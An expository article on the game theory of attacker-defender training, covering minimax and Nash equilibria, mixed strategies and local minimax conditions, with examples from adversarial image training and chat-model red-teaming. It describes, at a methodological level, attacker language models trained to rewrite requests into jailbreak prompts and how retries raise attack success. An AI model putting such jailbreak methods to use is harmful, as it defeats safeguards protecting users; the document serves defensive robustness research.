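# Local minimax points in attacker-defender training of neural networks

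## What attacker-defender training computes

Attacker-defender training is a family of methods that train a neural network, the defender, while an attacker searches for inputs on which it fails. The attacker targets the current version of the defender, so the attacks change as the defender does. For image classifiers, the method is called adversarial training. More recent work applies it to chat models, with a second language model writing the prompts that the chat model has to withstand.

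The usual mathematical description is a game with two players and a single payoff. Write x for the defender's choice, normally the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and y for the attacker's. The payoff f(x, y) is the loss that x suffers under y. The defender lowers it and the attacker raises it, and since one side's gain is the other's loss the game is zero-sum. Training aims at the problem

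min over x of max over y of f(x, y),

which reads from the inside out: for every candidate defender, find the attack that hurts it most, then choose the defender whose worst attack hurts least.

For image classifiers the standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let the attacker shift every pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The loss L is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With N training images a_1, …, a_N, the attacker picks a separate perturbation δ_i for each, as *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent* (2021) writes it out:

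f(x, y) = (1/N) Σ L(x, a_i + δ_i), with y = (δ_1, …, δ_N).

Here y is a long list, and because δ_i affects only its own image, the maximum over y splits into N separate searches.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a chat-model counterpart. The attacker rewrites a seed request into a prompt, the defender answers, and a judge model scores the exchange with a reward r between −1 and 1. The defender is trained to maximize r, so f is the average of −r over prompts and replies. Some of the seeds are harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look dangerous, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. One network plays both roles under different instructions, so x and y stand for two ways of behaving, not two separate sets of weights. Wen, He and colleagues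 (2026), in *MAGIC*, instead give the attacker its own weights, arguing that opposite objectives pull shared weights in conflicting directions.

### The worst-case loss

Hold the defender x fixed and let the attacker do its best. The result is the worst-case loss

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

and the training problem is simply to minimise φ. A claim that a network is robust is a claim about φ. If φ(x) is small then, as Mądry and colleagues stress, no permitted attack works, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

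A loss measured on any particular attack y is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since f(x, y) ≤ φ(x). A test with the attacks at hand can therefore err only by making the defender look too good. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate. They call the shortfall the model's obscurity to the attack, and it can account for nearly all of a defence's measured accuracy. A denoising defence for ImageNet classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation fell to 0% under their stronger search. The effect is milder for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, whose accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step search used in training and 45.8% when the same search ran for twenty steps.

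Liu and colleagues report something similar for chat models. A defender they trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless against that set. But on adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the Qwen2.5-14B version had an attack success rate (the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful response, as scored by a judge model) of 51%. The rate was 74% before any of this training and 27% for a model trained against an attacker that kept changing. Changing the attacker during training evidently helps a good deal, but the 27% also comes from one set of prompts, and a better attack on the same requests could only raise it. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) describes such tests as snapshots of one attacker and one defender, and adds that a defender trained only against the best-known attack can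 remain vulnerable to a different one.

There is a second gap, between f and the failure that people care about. Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 and gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so practitioners use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this substitution works for the defender but not for the attacker. In a ten-class version of their example, one perturbation leaves the network almost undecided, with probability 0.11 on the correct class and 0.10 or less on every other. Another gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropies are about 2.2 and 0.7, so an attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, although only the second makes the network wrong. A low φ still rules out errors, since a misclassified image always has a cross-entropy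 of at least 0.69. But the attack with the highest loss need not cause an error, so a defender can train on near-ties while real errors go unfound.

Language-model games depart from the pure zero-sum form in another way. Wen and colleagues give their attacker a bonus for correct formatting in addition to the negative of the defender's reward. The two players' rewards therefore no longer sum to zero, and results about zero-sum games apply only to the safety part of the reward.

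### One round of training

No one can compute φ exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses gradients to update the two players in turn. The gradient of f in x, written ∇ₓf, lists the slope of f along each coordinate of x and points in the direction of steepest increase. ∇ᵧf is the corresponding gradient in y. Each round goes as follows.

1. Take the current defender x_t and a batch of inputs.
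2. Search for an attack y_t that makes f(x_t, y_t) large.
3. Hold the attack still and move the defender a small step η downhill: x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇ₓf(x_t, y_t).
4. Return to step 1 with the new defender.

In the image case, step 2 starts at a random point within the pixel budget. It then takes seven steps of size 2, each in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and clips the perturbation back into the budget after every step. The literature calls this projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here it increases the loss. After updating the weights, the algorithm discards the perturbations, and the next time it uses an image, it starts the search again from a new random point.

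When the attacker is a network, y is its weights, which persist from round to round. Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on worked examples of prompt rewriting, because an ordinary instruction-tuned model mostly refuses to write attacks. They then freeze the attacker and train the defender for a number of steps. For each prompt the attacker writes, the defender writes a group of replies, a judge scores them, and the update makes the above-average replies more likely. Next, they freeze the defender and train the attacker, which writes a group of candidate prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also freezes one model while training the other and swaps them every N steps. The same attack score enters the two models' rewards with opposite signs. Liu and colleagues instead update both roles from the same batch of exchanges.

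The training loss measures different things depending on whether the attacker is a fresh search or a network. A fresh search responds to the current defender, and its shortfall from φ depends only on how close seven steps get to the maximum. An attacker network retains behavior learned against earlier defenders. It must also use one set of weights for every seed request, so the maximum no longer separates by input, and even the best weights may reach a much lower loss than the best prompt for each request would. People who attack the released model can choose a different prompt for each request, so a claim about deployment requires taking the "max over y" over prompts rather than over attacker weights.

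Even if step 2 finds a worst attack, step 3 can raise φ. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the slopes of functions such as φ, from which they concluded that stepping against the gradient at a worst attack lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises φ at every learning rate. This can happen when attacks tie. Suppose the defender has two weights and two attacks have payoffs x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂, which both equal 0 at (0, 0). A step of size η against the gradient of the first leads to (−η, −2η), where the first payoff has dropped to −5η but the second has risen to 3η. φ therefore rises, although lowering x₁ alone would have reduced both payoffs. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues derived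 a corrected direction that did better early in training, but plain PGD training still did better on networks with the common ReLU and batch-normalisation layers, which they could not explain. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that the alternation can also fail to converge, even for a linear classifier.

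### Who moves first

In the problem min over x of max over y, the defender chooses x first, and the attacker chooses y after seeing it. Game theorists call this sequential play, as opposed to simultaneous play, in which neither side sees the other's choice. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) uses adversarial training as its standard example of a sequential game.

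This order, with the defender moving first, matches deployment. A developer fixes the weights at release, and anyone who wants to break the model can then probe it for as long as they like. The defender's x is the whole rule that turns prompts into replies, so it is settled before the first prompt arrives, even though the attacker speaks first within a conversation. Wen and colleagues set up their game in the order of the conversation, with the attacker moving first.

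Reversing the order gives max over y of min over x, the value when the attacker commits first and the defender adapts. This value never exceeds the value in the original order, because the defender does at least as well by moving second, and it can be much lower. Suppose a developer can install one of two filters, each of which stops a different one of two jailbreaks, and an unblocked jailbreak causes a loss of 1. If the developer chooses the filter first, the attacker uses the jailbreak it doesn't stop, and the loss is 1. If the attacker chooses the jailbreak first, the developer installs the filter that stops it, and the loss is 0. Retraining a model on last month's attacks and then testing it on those same attacks measures the loss when the attacker moves first.

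### When the order does not matter

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. It is concave if the line never runs above, as with a dome. A payoff is convex-concave when it is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. For such payoffs Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 says that

min over x of max over y of f(x, y) = max over y of min over x of f(x, y),

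provided that f is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions there is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, however large the change. This is what makes equilibrium attractive as a goal for training. The attacker at y* has nothing better anywhere, so f(x*, y*) = φ(x*), and the loss on the attack found in training is the worst-case loss.

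Convexity also makes equilibrium easy to recognise. A stationary point is a pair of choices at which both gradients are zero. If a choice lies on the edge of the permitted set, as when a perturbation uses its whole pixel budget, the condition is instead that no permitted direction has a slope in that player's favour. A convex function is flat only at its minimum, and a concave function only at its maximum. A stationary point of a convex-concave payoff is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so a local check is enough to show that no possible attack would do better. Jin and colleagues note that variants of gradient descent-ascent, in which the defender steps down the gradient and the attacker steps up it, find approximate equilibria efficiently in this setting.

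Neural networks break both halves of the condition. On the defender's side, a simple example is a network with two weights that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but it is 1 at the midpoint (0, 0), where convexity would require 0. On the attacker's side, the evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from many random points around the same image and found many local maxima that were far apart. These maxima had very similar loss values, but the loss was lower along the lines between them, which is impossible for a concave function.

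The trouble comes from the weights, not necessarily from the underlying game. In the chat-model game, the expected reward is linear in the attacker's probabilities over prompts and in the defender's probabilities over replies, so the payoff is convex-concave when the policies are unrestricted. But training changes weights, and the map from weights to probabilities is highly nonlinear. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) study this hidden structure and prove that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, with high probability over a random start, when each player is a sufficiently wide two-layer network. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training samples. Apart from a bilinear term that couples the players, the payoff must also be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's.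 Current classifiers and chat models are far from meeting these conditions.

The theorem holds for any continuous payoff f on closed and bounded sets if both players can randomise. A pure strategy is a single choice, such as one weight vector, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. The expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, and Glicksberg proved in 1952 that the two orders of play then have the same value and an equilibrium exists. In the filter example, each side tosses a coin and the expected loss is 1/2 in either order. The training loops described above return one weight vector, which is a pure strategy. To use Glicksberg's result, a developer would have to keep a distribution over networks and draw from it after the attacker has committed to a prompt. Jin and colleagues show that an equal mixture of finitely many defenders comes within ε of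 the equilibrium value if the payoff has bounded slope, but their bound on the number of defenders needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the attacker's choice.

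## Why a global Nash equilibrium may not exist

If each player must settle on a single choice, an equilibrium can be missing even when the payoff is smooth. Jin and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = sin(x + y),

where x and y are single numbers. Whatever x the defender picks, the attacker can answer with y = π/2 − x, and the payoff is 1, the highest value the sine can take. Whatever y the attacker picks, the defender can answer with x = −π/2 − y, and the payoff is −1. At a Nash equilibrium both players would already be giving their best answer, so the payoff would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Whoever moves second wins outright: min over x of max over y is 1, and max over y of min over x is −1.

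This example has no local Nash equilibrium either. A local Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) from which neither player can gain by slightly changing its own choice alone. The first-order condition is that both first derivatives are zero. Here both equal cos(x + y), which is zero when x + y = π/2 + kπ for a whole number k. The second-order condition is that the second derivative in x is not negative and the second derivative in y is not positive. Here both equal −sin(x + y), which is −1 at these points when k is even and +1 when k is odd. For even k, the defender is at a local maximum in x and gains by moving x slightly in either direction. For odd k, the attacker is at a local minimum in y and gains by moving y slightly in either direction.

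### The global minimax point

A global minimax point is a defender x* that minimises the worst-case loss φ, paired with an attack y* that achieves that loss. Jin and colleagues point out that one always exists when f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. φ is then continuous too, so it has a minimum at some x*, and f(x*, y) has a maximum at some y*. This argument doesn't require convexity, but it does require continuity. Classification error is discontinuous, so defenders may get arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case loss without any of them reaching it.

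The sine game meets the conditions if x and y are angles on a circle. Then φ(x) = 1 for every x, so any defender paired with its best attack is a global minimax point. At (0, π/2), for example, the payoff is 1 and no other defender has a lower worst-case loss. Global minimax is the right standard for a developer who has to release first, but it doesn't guarantee a low loss. x* can also be a poor response to y*. In this example, a defender who knew that the attacker would stay at π/2 could move to π and reduce the payoff to −1.

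Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a global minimax point, and it has a further property: y* is hard for all defenders, not just for x*. For any other defender x,

φ(x) ≥ f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) = φ(x*).

Anyone who holds y* can therefore confirm that x* is the best possible defender by minimising the loss against that one attack. Without an equilibrium, no single attack can prove this, and the proof requires a lower bound on φ for every rival defender. So a missing equilibrium costs the developer this certificate, and it makes the order of play matter, but a best defender still exists. (The local version of the minimax point has no such guarantee of existence.)

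### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that a game of binary classification has no pure Nash equilibrium. The defender chooses a continuous function and labels each input positive or negative according to the function's sign. The attacker may move every input by at most a distance d. The payoff is the error rate on the moved inputs minus a penalty λΩ, where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves, which represents a limited number of queries, or the average distance moved. The result holds for both choices of Ω and assumes that both labels occur with positive probability in every region of the input space.

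The proof starts with any classifier and the attacker's best reply to it. Because the attacker is penalized for moving inputs, it moves only those that the classifier gets right and that lie close enough to the boundary to be pushed across. It therefore moves every positive example out of a thin strip on the positive side of the boundary. The negative examples there were already misclassified, so the attacker leaves them alone, and the assumption about the labels ensures that there are some. The strip now holds only negative examples, but the classifier labels it positive. The defender would gain by relabelling it, so the classifier was not a best reply to the attack. The proof omits one case, a classifier that gives every input the same label. Such a classifier has no boundary to attack, and it forms an equilibrium if that label is so common that ignoring the input is already optimal.

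A one-dimensional example shows the penalty's effect. Let the two labels be equally common, with positive examples normally distributed around 1 and negative ones around −1, both with standard deviation 1, and let d be 0.5. A classifier with its boundary at 0 misclassifies 16% of examples without an attack and 31% under the best attack. Without a penalty, the attacker can shift every positive example 0.5 to the left and every negative one 0.5 to the right. The distributions are then centred on 0.5 and −0.5, and 0 is still the best boundary. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a pure equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues describe a case of this kind and call it trivial, because the attacker also moves inputs that were already misclassified or that can't reach the boundary.

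Those pointless moves keep the defender from changing its classifier. If each move carries a penalty, however small, the attacker stops making them and moves only the examples that cross the boundary. The defender can then relabel the two strips between 0 and ±0.5, which cuts its error against this attack from 31% to 7%. But the relabelled classifier has three boundaries instead of one, and the attacker's best reply to it raises the error to 50%.

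The penalty therefore determines whether an exact equilibrium exists, but a small penalty hardly changes the min-max and max-min values, because it subtracts at most λ from the payoff. In the bell-curve game, the pair in which the attacker shifts everything remains within λ of an equilibrium, since the defender still has nothing to gain and the attacker can gain at most λ by avoiding the penalty. The min-max and max-min values thus also differ by at most λ.

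Pinot and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". The proof establishes only that the best attack changes whenever the defender retrains against the previous one, which is compatible with a low worst-case loss. If every positive example lay more than 2d from every negative one, a classifier could withstand all attacks, the attacker would do best to move nothing, and the pair would be an equilibrium. The proof rules this case out by assuming that both labels occur everywhere, which is doubtful for photographs because a clear picture of a truck is never a picture of a cat.

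### When a single classifier is enough

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium does exist in a closely related game. Their defender may label any measurable set of inputs positive, however irregular its shape. Their attacker can move examples a distance of at most d, may split the examples at one point between several destinations, and incurs no penalty for moving them. When inputs are vectors of real numbers, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, and both players have an optimal choice. If the labels are equally common, the attacker's optimal choice is to make the input distributions of the two labels as similar as the distance limit allows. The value is then the error of the best classifier for the shifted distributions, which is 31% in the bell-curve example. For more general spaces, Pydi and Jog prove that the two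 orders of play have equal values, but not that an optimal set of positive inputs exists.

They attribute the contrast with Pinot and colleagues to the penalty, which they say replaces the distance limit. But the attacker in the earlier paper faces both the penalty and the limit, so the only relevant difference is whether the attacker is penalized for moving. The bell-curve equilibrium needs only one boundary, at 0.

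The wide choice of classifiers also makes randomisation unnecessary. Suppose that a random classifier labels an input a as positive with probability p(a). Against a negative example, the attacker moves to the reachable input with the highest p and succeeds with that probability. Now suppose that the defender instead draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and labels an input a as positive exactly when p(a) > t. The attacker succeeds against a negative example if some reachable input has p above t, and the probability of this is again the highest reachable p. The same holds for positive examples. The worst-case error of the random classifier is therefore the average of the worst-case errors of these deterministic classifiers, so at least one of them does at least as well as the random classifier. The argument requires two labels, free moves, and a defender who can use every classifier that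 the thresholds produce, which a fixed network architecture may not allow.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the defender can choose between only two classifiers. Half the examples are negative and lie at 0, and the rest are positive and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier labels only inputs below −1/2 positive, and the other labels only inputs above 1/2 positive. Under attack, each is wrong on every example. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss lowers the expected error to 3/4, because the attacker has to guess in which direction to push the examples at 0. If the attacker also chooses that direction with a fair coin toss, neither player can improve by changing strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

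Yet a classifier that labels everything negative has an error of only 1/2 under any attack. The threshold argument produces two classifiers from the coin toss, and this is one of them. The other labels both outer regions positive and is always wrong under attack, so their average error is 3/4. Randomising helped in this example only because the all-negative classifier was not available.

When the attacker is penalised for moving inputs, randomising can help even a defender with an unlimited choice of classifiers. Pinot and colleagues prove that the defender can lower the penalised worst-case loss of any deterministic classifier by sometimes substituting a second classifier that is a best reply to the optimal attack on the first. If the penalty is λ times the share of inputs moved, the second classifier must be used with probability below both λ and 1 − λ. Randomising helps because the attacker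 incurs the full penalty for a move that works only some of the time, and exploiting the second classifier's weaknesses alone gains less than the penalty. The improvement is always smaller than λ, though, because the first classifier is still used with probability above 1 − λ.

Measured gains from mixing networks have varied. On CIFAR10, Pinot and colleagues report 55% accuracy under attack for an 80:20 mixture of two networks, against 42% for one adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues tested their mixtures with a different attack that used 100 steps and five restarts, and report gains of more than 1 percentage point over a single network.

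### Equilibria in mixed strategies

The sine game has an equilibrium if both players can randomize. If the defender chooses x = 0 or x = π with equal probability, the expected payoff is ½ sin(y) + ½ sin(y + π) = 0, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can do the same, so the value is 0 in either order of play.

Glicksberg's theorem covers this case because the sine is continuous. Classification error is not, and Meunier and colleagues prove a version that allows for it. The defender chooses a probability distribution over network weights. The attacker chooses a distribution of perturbed examples, each within the distance limit of an original. The expected loss is again linear in each distribution, and the attacker's set of distributions is convex and compact, so a minimax theorem applies. The main conditions concern the loss:

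- It lies between 0 and some fixed bound.
- As a function of the input it is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. The error of a continuous two-class network qualifies if ties count as errors.

Then the two orders of play have the same value, and the attacker has an optimal choice. For every δ > 0, the defender has a distribution whose worst-case expected loss is within δ of that value. Together, these strategies form an approximate equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of weights is also compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights (its value at a point is never above the values it approaches near that point). Cross-entropy with bounded weights and inputs is lower semicontinuous. Classification error, the quantity people care about, generally is not when ties count as errors, so the theorem guarantees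 only an approximate equilibrium for it. An exact equilibrium does exist for classification error if the defender mixes a fixed, finite collection of networks.

If the attacker knows the defender's mixture of classifiers, it does not need to randomise, because each input has a single best perturbation. Randomising helps the attacker only when it has to commit before the defender does. Meunier and colleagues identify one case in which the defender never needs to randomise either, which is when the set of weights is convex and the loss is convex in the weights. Replacing a mixture with the single classifier that has its average weights then never raises the loss. This result does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

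### Deploying one set of weights

The equilibrium value holds only if the network is drawn after the attack is fixed, though the attacker may know the distribution over networks. If a developer draws a network once and releases it, people can attack that network. The loss then rises from 0 back to 1 in the sine game, and from 3/4 to 1 in the three-point example. In general, the expected loss after a public draw is the average of φ over the mixture, which can't be lower than the smallest φ of any single network. A developer who must release one deterministic network therefore does best with a global minimax point. A low equilibrium value in mixed strategies is no evidence that any single network is that robust.

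A developer can keep the benefit by drawing a new network for each query and hiding the draw. The defender's expected payoff is then at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the attacker does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) derives this property for a different classification game. But the guarantee is only an average over single attempts, and an attacker who needs just one success can repeat the same attack. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Chat models have this problem even with fixed weights, because they usually sample their replies. One set of weights therefore amounts to a mixed strategy over replies, and a user can ask again.

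Another option, proposed in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), is to turn the mixture back into a deterministic classifier by drawing several copies in advance and taking a majority vote. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. Voting can lose some of the benefit of the mixture, because the vote is wrong wherever at least half the copies are wrong. Its error can therefore be up to about twice that of the random classifier. In the three-point example, any odd number of copies votes like one of the two original classifiers, and the error is 1 again.

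### One pair of networks with limited capacity

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, look for an equilibrium in which each player uses a single network. They start from games whose payoff is nonconvex-nonconcave in the weights but bilinear in what the networks represent, that is, linear in each player's function or probability distribution when the other's is fixed.

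1. Let each player use averages of networks. The sets of available functions and distributions become convex, and Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium.
2. Replace each average by one with a finite number of components. To stay within ε of the equilibrium value, the number needed grows roughly as the number of parameters per component divided by ε².
3. Build one large network that contains all the components. For functions, the small networks sit side by side and the last layer averages their outputs. For distributions, the large network uses its random input to select a component.

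The result is a pair (x*, y*) of networks with p parameters each for which

max over small y of f(x*, y) ≤ min over small x of f(x, y*) + ε + 2L/R.

Here R is the bound on the size of the weights, and L measures how fast the payoff can change with the represented functions or distributions. A network is "small" if its number of parameters q is at most of the order of ε√p. This limit follows from steps 2 and 3, because about q/ε² components with q parameters each have to fit into p parameters. The exact bound also has a constant factor and is divided by the square root of a logarithm.

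The equilibrium in this theorem is approximate both because of the error terms ε and 2L/R and because it holds only against much smaller opponents. With 10 billion parameters and ε = 0.01, the factor ε√p in the bound on opponent size is 1,000, before the constant and the logarithm are included. Gidel and colleagues note that the bound gives no guarantee when ε√p is below 1. Reducing ε tenfold requires about a hundred times as many parameters to protect against opponents of the same size.

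The theorem also does not cover the games described in the previous section. The theorem's examples are the Wasserstein GAN, in which one network generates images and another scores them, and Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields. Ordinary adversarial training is not bilinear, because cross-entropy is nonlinear in a classifier's outputs. A chat-model game is closer to the theorem's setting, because its expected reward is bilinear in the probabilities of prompts and replies. But the proof constructs fully connected networks that turn one random number into a sample, whereas a language model writes its reply token by token in response to a prompt.

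Gidel and colleagues tested a three-battlefield version of Blotto that goes somewhat beyond the theorem, giving each network 16 random inputs. Under gradient descent-ascent, the advantage of a best response over the trained strategy shrank during training. They computed that best response by searching directly over troop allocations, which is a stronger check than the theorem's comparison with small networks.

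## Definitions of local optimality

Gradient training moves each player in small steps, so it can directly show at most that neither player has a better choice nearby. This condition has two precise definitions, which differ in whether the attacker may respond when the defender makes a small change.

A local Nash equilibrium allows no reply. Formally, it is a pair (x*, y*) for which there is a distance δ > 0 such that

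f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

for every permitted x within δ of x* and every permitted y within δ of y*. The left inequality is the attacker's condition, and the right one is the defender's, with the attack held still.

Jin and colleagues keep the left inequality and change the right one. In their definition, (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ up to δ₀

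f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x, y′)

for all x within δ of x* and all y within δ of y*. The defender moves by at most δ, and the attacker then moves by at most h(δ), the response radius. The response radius can be much larger than δ, for example 100δ or √δ. It only has to shrink to zero, so that payoffs far from the pair have no influence.

Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, because the attacker can always stay at y*. The largest payoff near y* is at least f(x, y*), and at a local Nash equilibrium f(x, y*) is at least f(x*, y*). The definition therefore holds with h(δ) = 0.

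An equivalent form is often easier to use. Let

g_ε(x) = max over y within ε of y* of f(x, y),

the largest payoff the attacker can reach inside a small ball around y*. This is a local version of the worst-case loss, and g_ε(x) ≤ φ(x). For continuous payoffs, Jin and colleagues prove that (x*, y*) is a local minimax point exactly when y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·) and x* is a local minimum of g_ε for every small enough ε.

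*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) removes the continuity assumption and shows that checking one sequence of radii that shrinks to zero is enough. Enlarging the ball never lowers the attacker's best payoff after the defender has moved. The payoff at x* itself stays at f(x*, y*), as long as the ball is small enough for y* to be the best attack in it. So if x* is a local minimum of g_ε for one radius, it is also one for somewhat larger radii. It also doesn't matter whether distance means Euclidean length or the largest change to any pixel.

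### Slopes and curvature

Suppose that f has continuous second derivatives and that neither choice lies on the edge of its permitted set. The second derivatives fall into three blocks:

- A = ∇²ₓₓf, the defender's Hessian, is the curvature of the payoff when only the defender moves.
- B = ∇²ᵧᵧf, the attacker's Hessian, is the curvature when only the attacker moves.
- C = ∇²ₓᵧf measures how a change in x alters the attacker's slope.

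A Hessian is positive definite (≻ 0) if the payoff curves upward in every direction and positive semidefinite (⪰ 0) if it curves downward in none. The signs ≺ 0 and ⪯ 0 stand for the reverse. Jin and colleagues give these conditions:

| | Local Nash equilibrium | Local minimax point |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, necessary | both gradients are zero | both gradients are zero |
| Second-order, necessary | A ⪰ 0 and B ⪯ 0 | B ⪯ 0 and, if B ≺ 0, also A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ ⪰ 0 |
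| Sufficient at a stationary point | A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0 | B ≺ 0 and A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ ≻ 0 |

Pairs that meet the sufficient conditions are called strict.

A local minimax point has to be stationary because the attacker's reply shrinks along with the defender's move, so it cannot cancel a slope in the defender's favour. Suppose the defender moves by u and the attacker replies with v. Since v alone cannot raise the payoff at x*, the payoff rises by at most ∇ₓf(x*, y* + v)·u plus smaller terms. As v shrinks, this gradient approaches ∇ₓf(x*, y*). If ∇ₓf(x*, y*) were not zero, the defender could lower the payoff by taking a small enough step against it, whatever small reply the attacker made.

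The matrix A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ is called the Schur complement of B. To see where it comes from, approximate the change in payoff near a stationary point by

½uᵀAu + uᵀCv + ½vᵀBv.

If B ≺ 0, the attacker's best reply to u is v = −B⁻¹Cᵀu. Substituting this gives ½uᵀ(A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ)u, so the Schur complement is the curvature the defender faces after the attacker readjusts. It adds the effect of the reply, −CB⁻¹Cᵀ, which is positive semidefinite, to the defender's own curvature, A. The reply has a large effect if the two choices interact strongly, or if the payoff falls off slowly around y*, so that the attacker can move far while losing little payoff.

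### A reply that punishes the defender's move

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

at the origin, where both slopes are zero. The defender's own curvature is A = −2. If the attack stays at 0, the payoff is −x², and any move by the defender lowers it. The origin is therefore not a local Nash equilibrium. But B = −2 and C = 5, so the Schur complement is

−2 − 5 × (−1/2) × 5 = −2 + 12.5 = 10.5,

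and the origin is a strict local minimax point.

Suppose the defender moves to x = 0.1. If the attack stays the same, the payoff falls from 0 to −0.01. But the attacker's best reply, y = 2.5x = 0.25, raises it to 0.0525, which leaves the defender worse off than before the move. A smaller reply can also leave the defender worse off. Replying with y = kx gives the payoff (−1 + 5k − k²)x², which is already positive at k = 0.21, so a response radius of 0.21δ is enough.

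At a local minimax point, the attacker's response must offset the drop in payoff along every direction in which the defender's own curvature is negative. If the defender has a second weight, x₂, and the payoff is −x₁² − x₂² + 5x₁y − y², changing x₂ alone lowers the payoff by x₂² and does not alter the attacker's best response. The Schur complement now has diagonal entries 10.5 and −2, so the origin is no longer a local minimax point.

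The conditions are inconclusive when the Schur complement is zero in some direction. In the sine game, A, B and C are all −1 at (0, π/2), so the Schur complement is −1 + 1 = 0. After any small move x, the attacker can reply with y = π/2 − x and restore the payoff to 1. The pair therefore satisfies the definition of a local minimax point, with response radius δ, although the game has no local Nash equilibrium.

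### Games without a local minimax point

Local minimax points can fail to exist too. Jin and colleagues prove this with

f(x, y) = y² − 2xy,

where both players choose numbers between −1 and 1. For a fixed x the payoff is convex in y, so an attack can be locally best only at y = 1 or y = −1. At y = 1 the payoff is 1 − 2x, and the defender gains by raising x. The attacker has no useful small reply, because 1 is still its best choice nearby. The defender can't escape to the edge x = 1 either, since y = 1 is no longer a local maximum there. By symmetry, the defender gains by lowering x when y = −1. No pair is left.

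The worst-case loss φ(x) = 1 + 2|x| is smallest at x = 0, so a best defender exists, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) are global minimax points. Neither is a local minimax point or even stationary, since the slope in x is −2 at the first and 2 at the second. The defender should stay at 0 because moving either way helps one of two attacks, y = 1 or y = −1, but a pair (x, y) contains only one of them. As x rises past 0, the best attack jumps from 1 to −1, and a response radius that shrinks to zero eventually excludes this jump. Jin and colleagues make the same point about global minimax points with the payoff 0.2xy − cos y.

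Such ties may be common in image classification, since Mądry and colleagues found many attacks on the same image that were far apart but had very similar losses.

A global minimax point may not be a local minimax point, even if it is stationary. Zhang and colleagues consider the payoff x³y at (0, 1). If the attacker can choose any y between −2 and 2, the attacker's maximum payoff is φ(x) = 2|x|³, and (0, 1) is both stationary and a global minimax point. But if the defender moves to a slightly negative x, the payoff becomes negative for every attack near y = 1.

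Either of two conditions rules out the jump in the best attack and ensures that a global minimax point is also a local one. Jin and colleagues prove this for payoffs where every local maximum in y is also global and the payoff curves strongly downward around it. In *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) assume only that, for each x near x*, some best attack lies within a fixed multiple of |x − x*| from y*.

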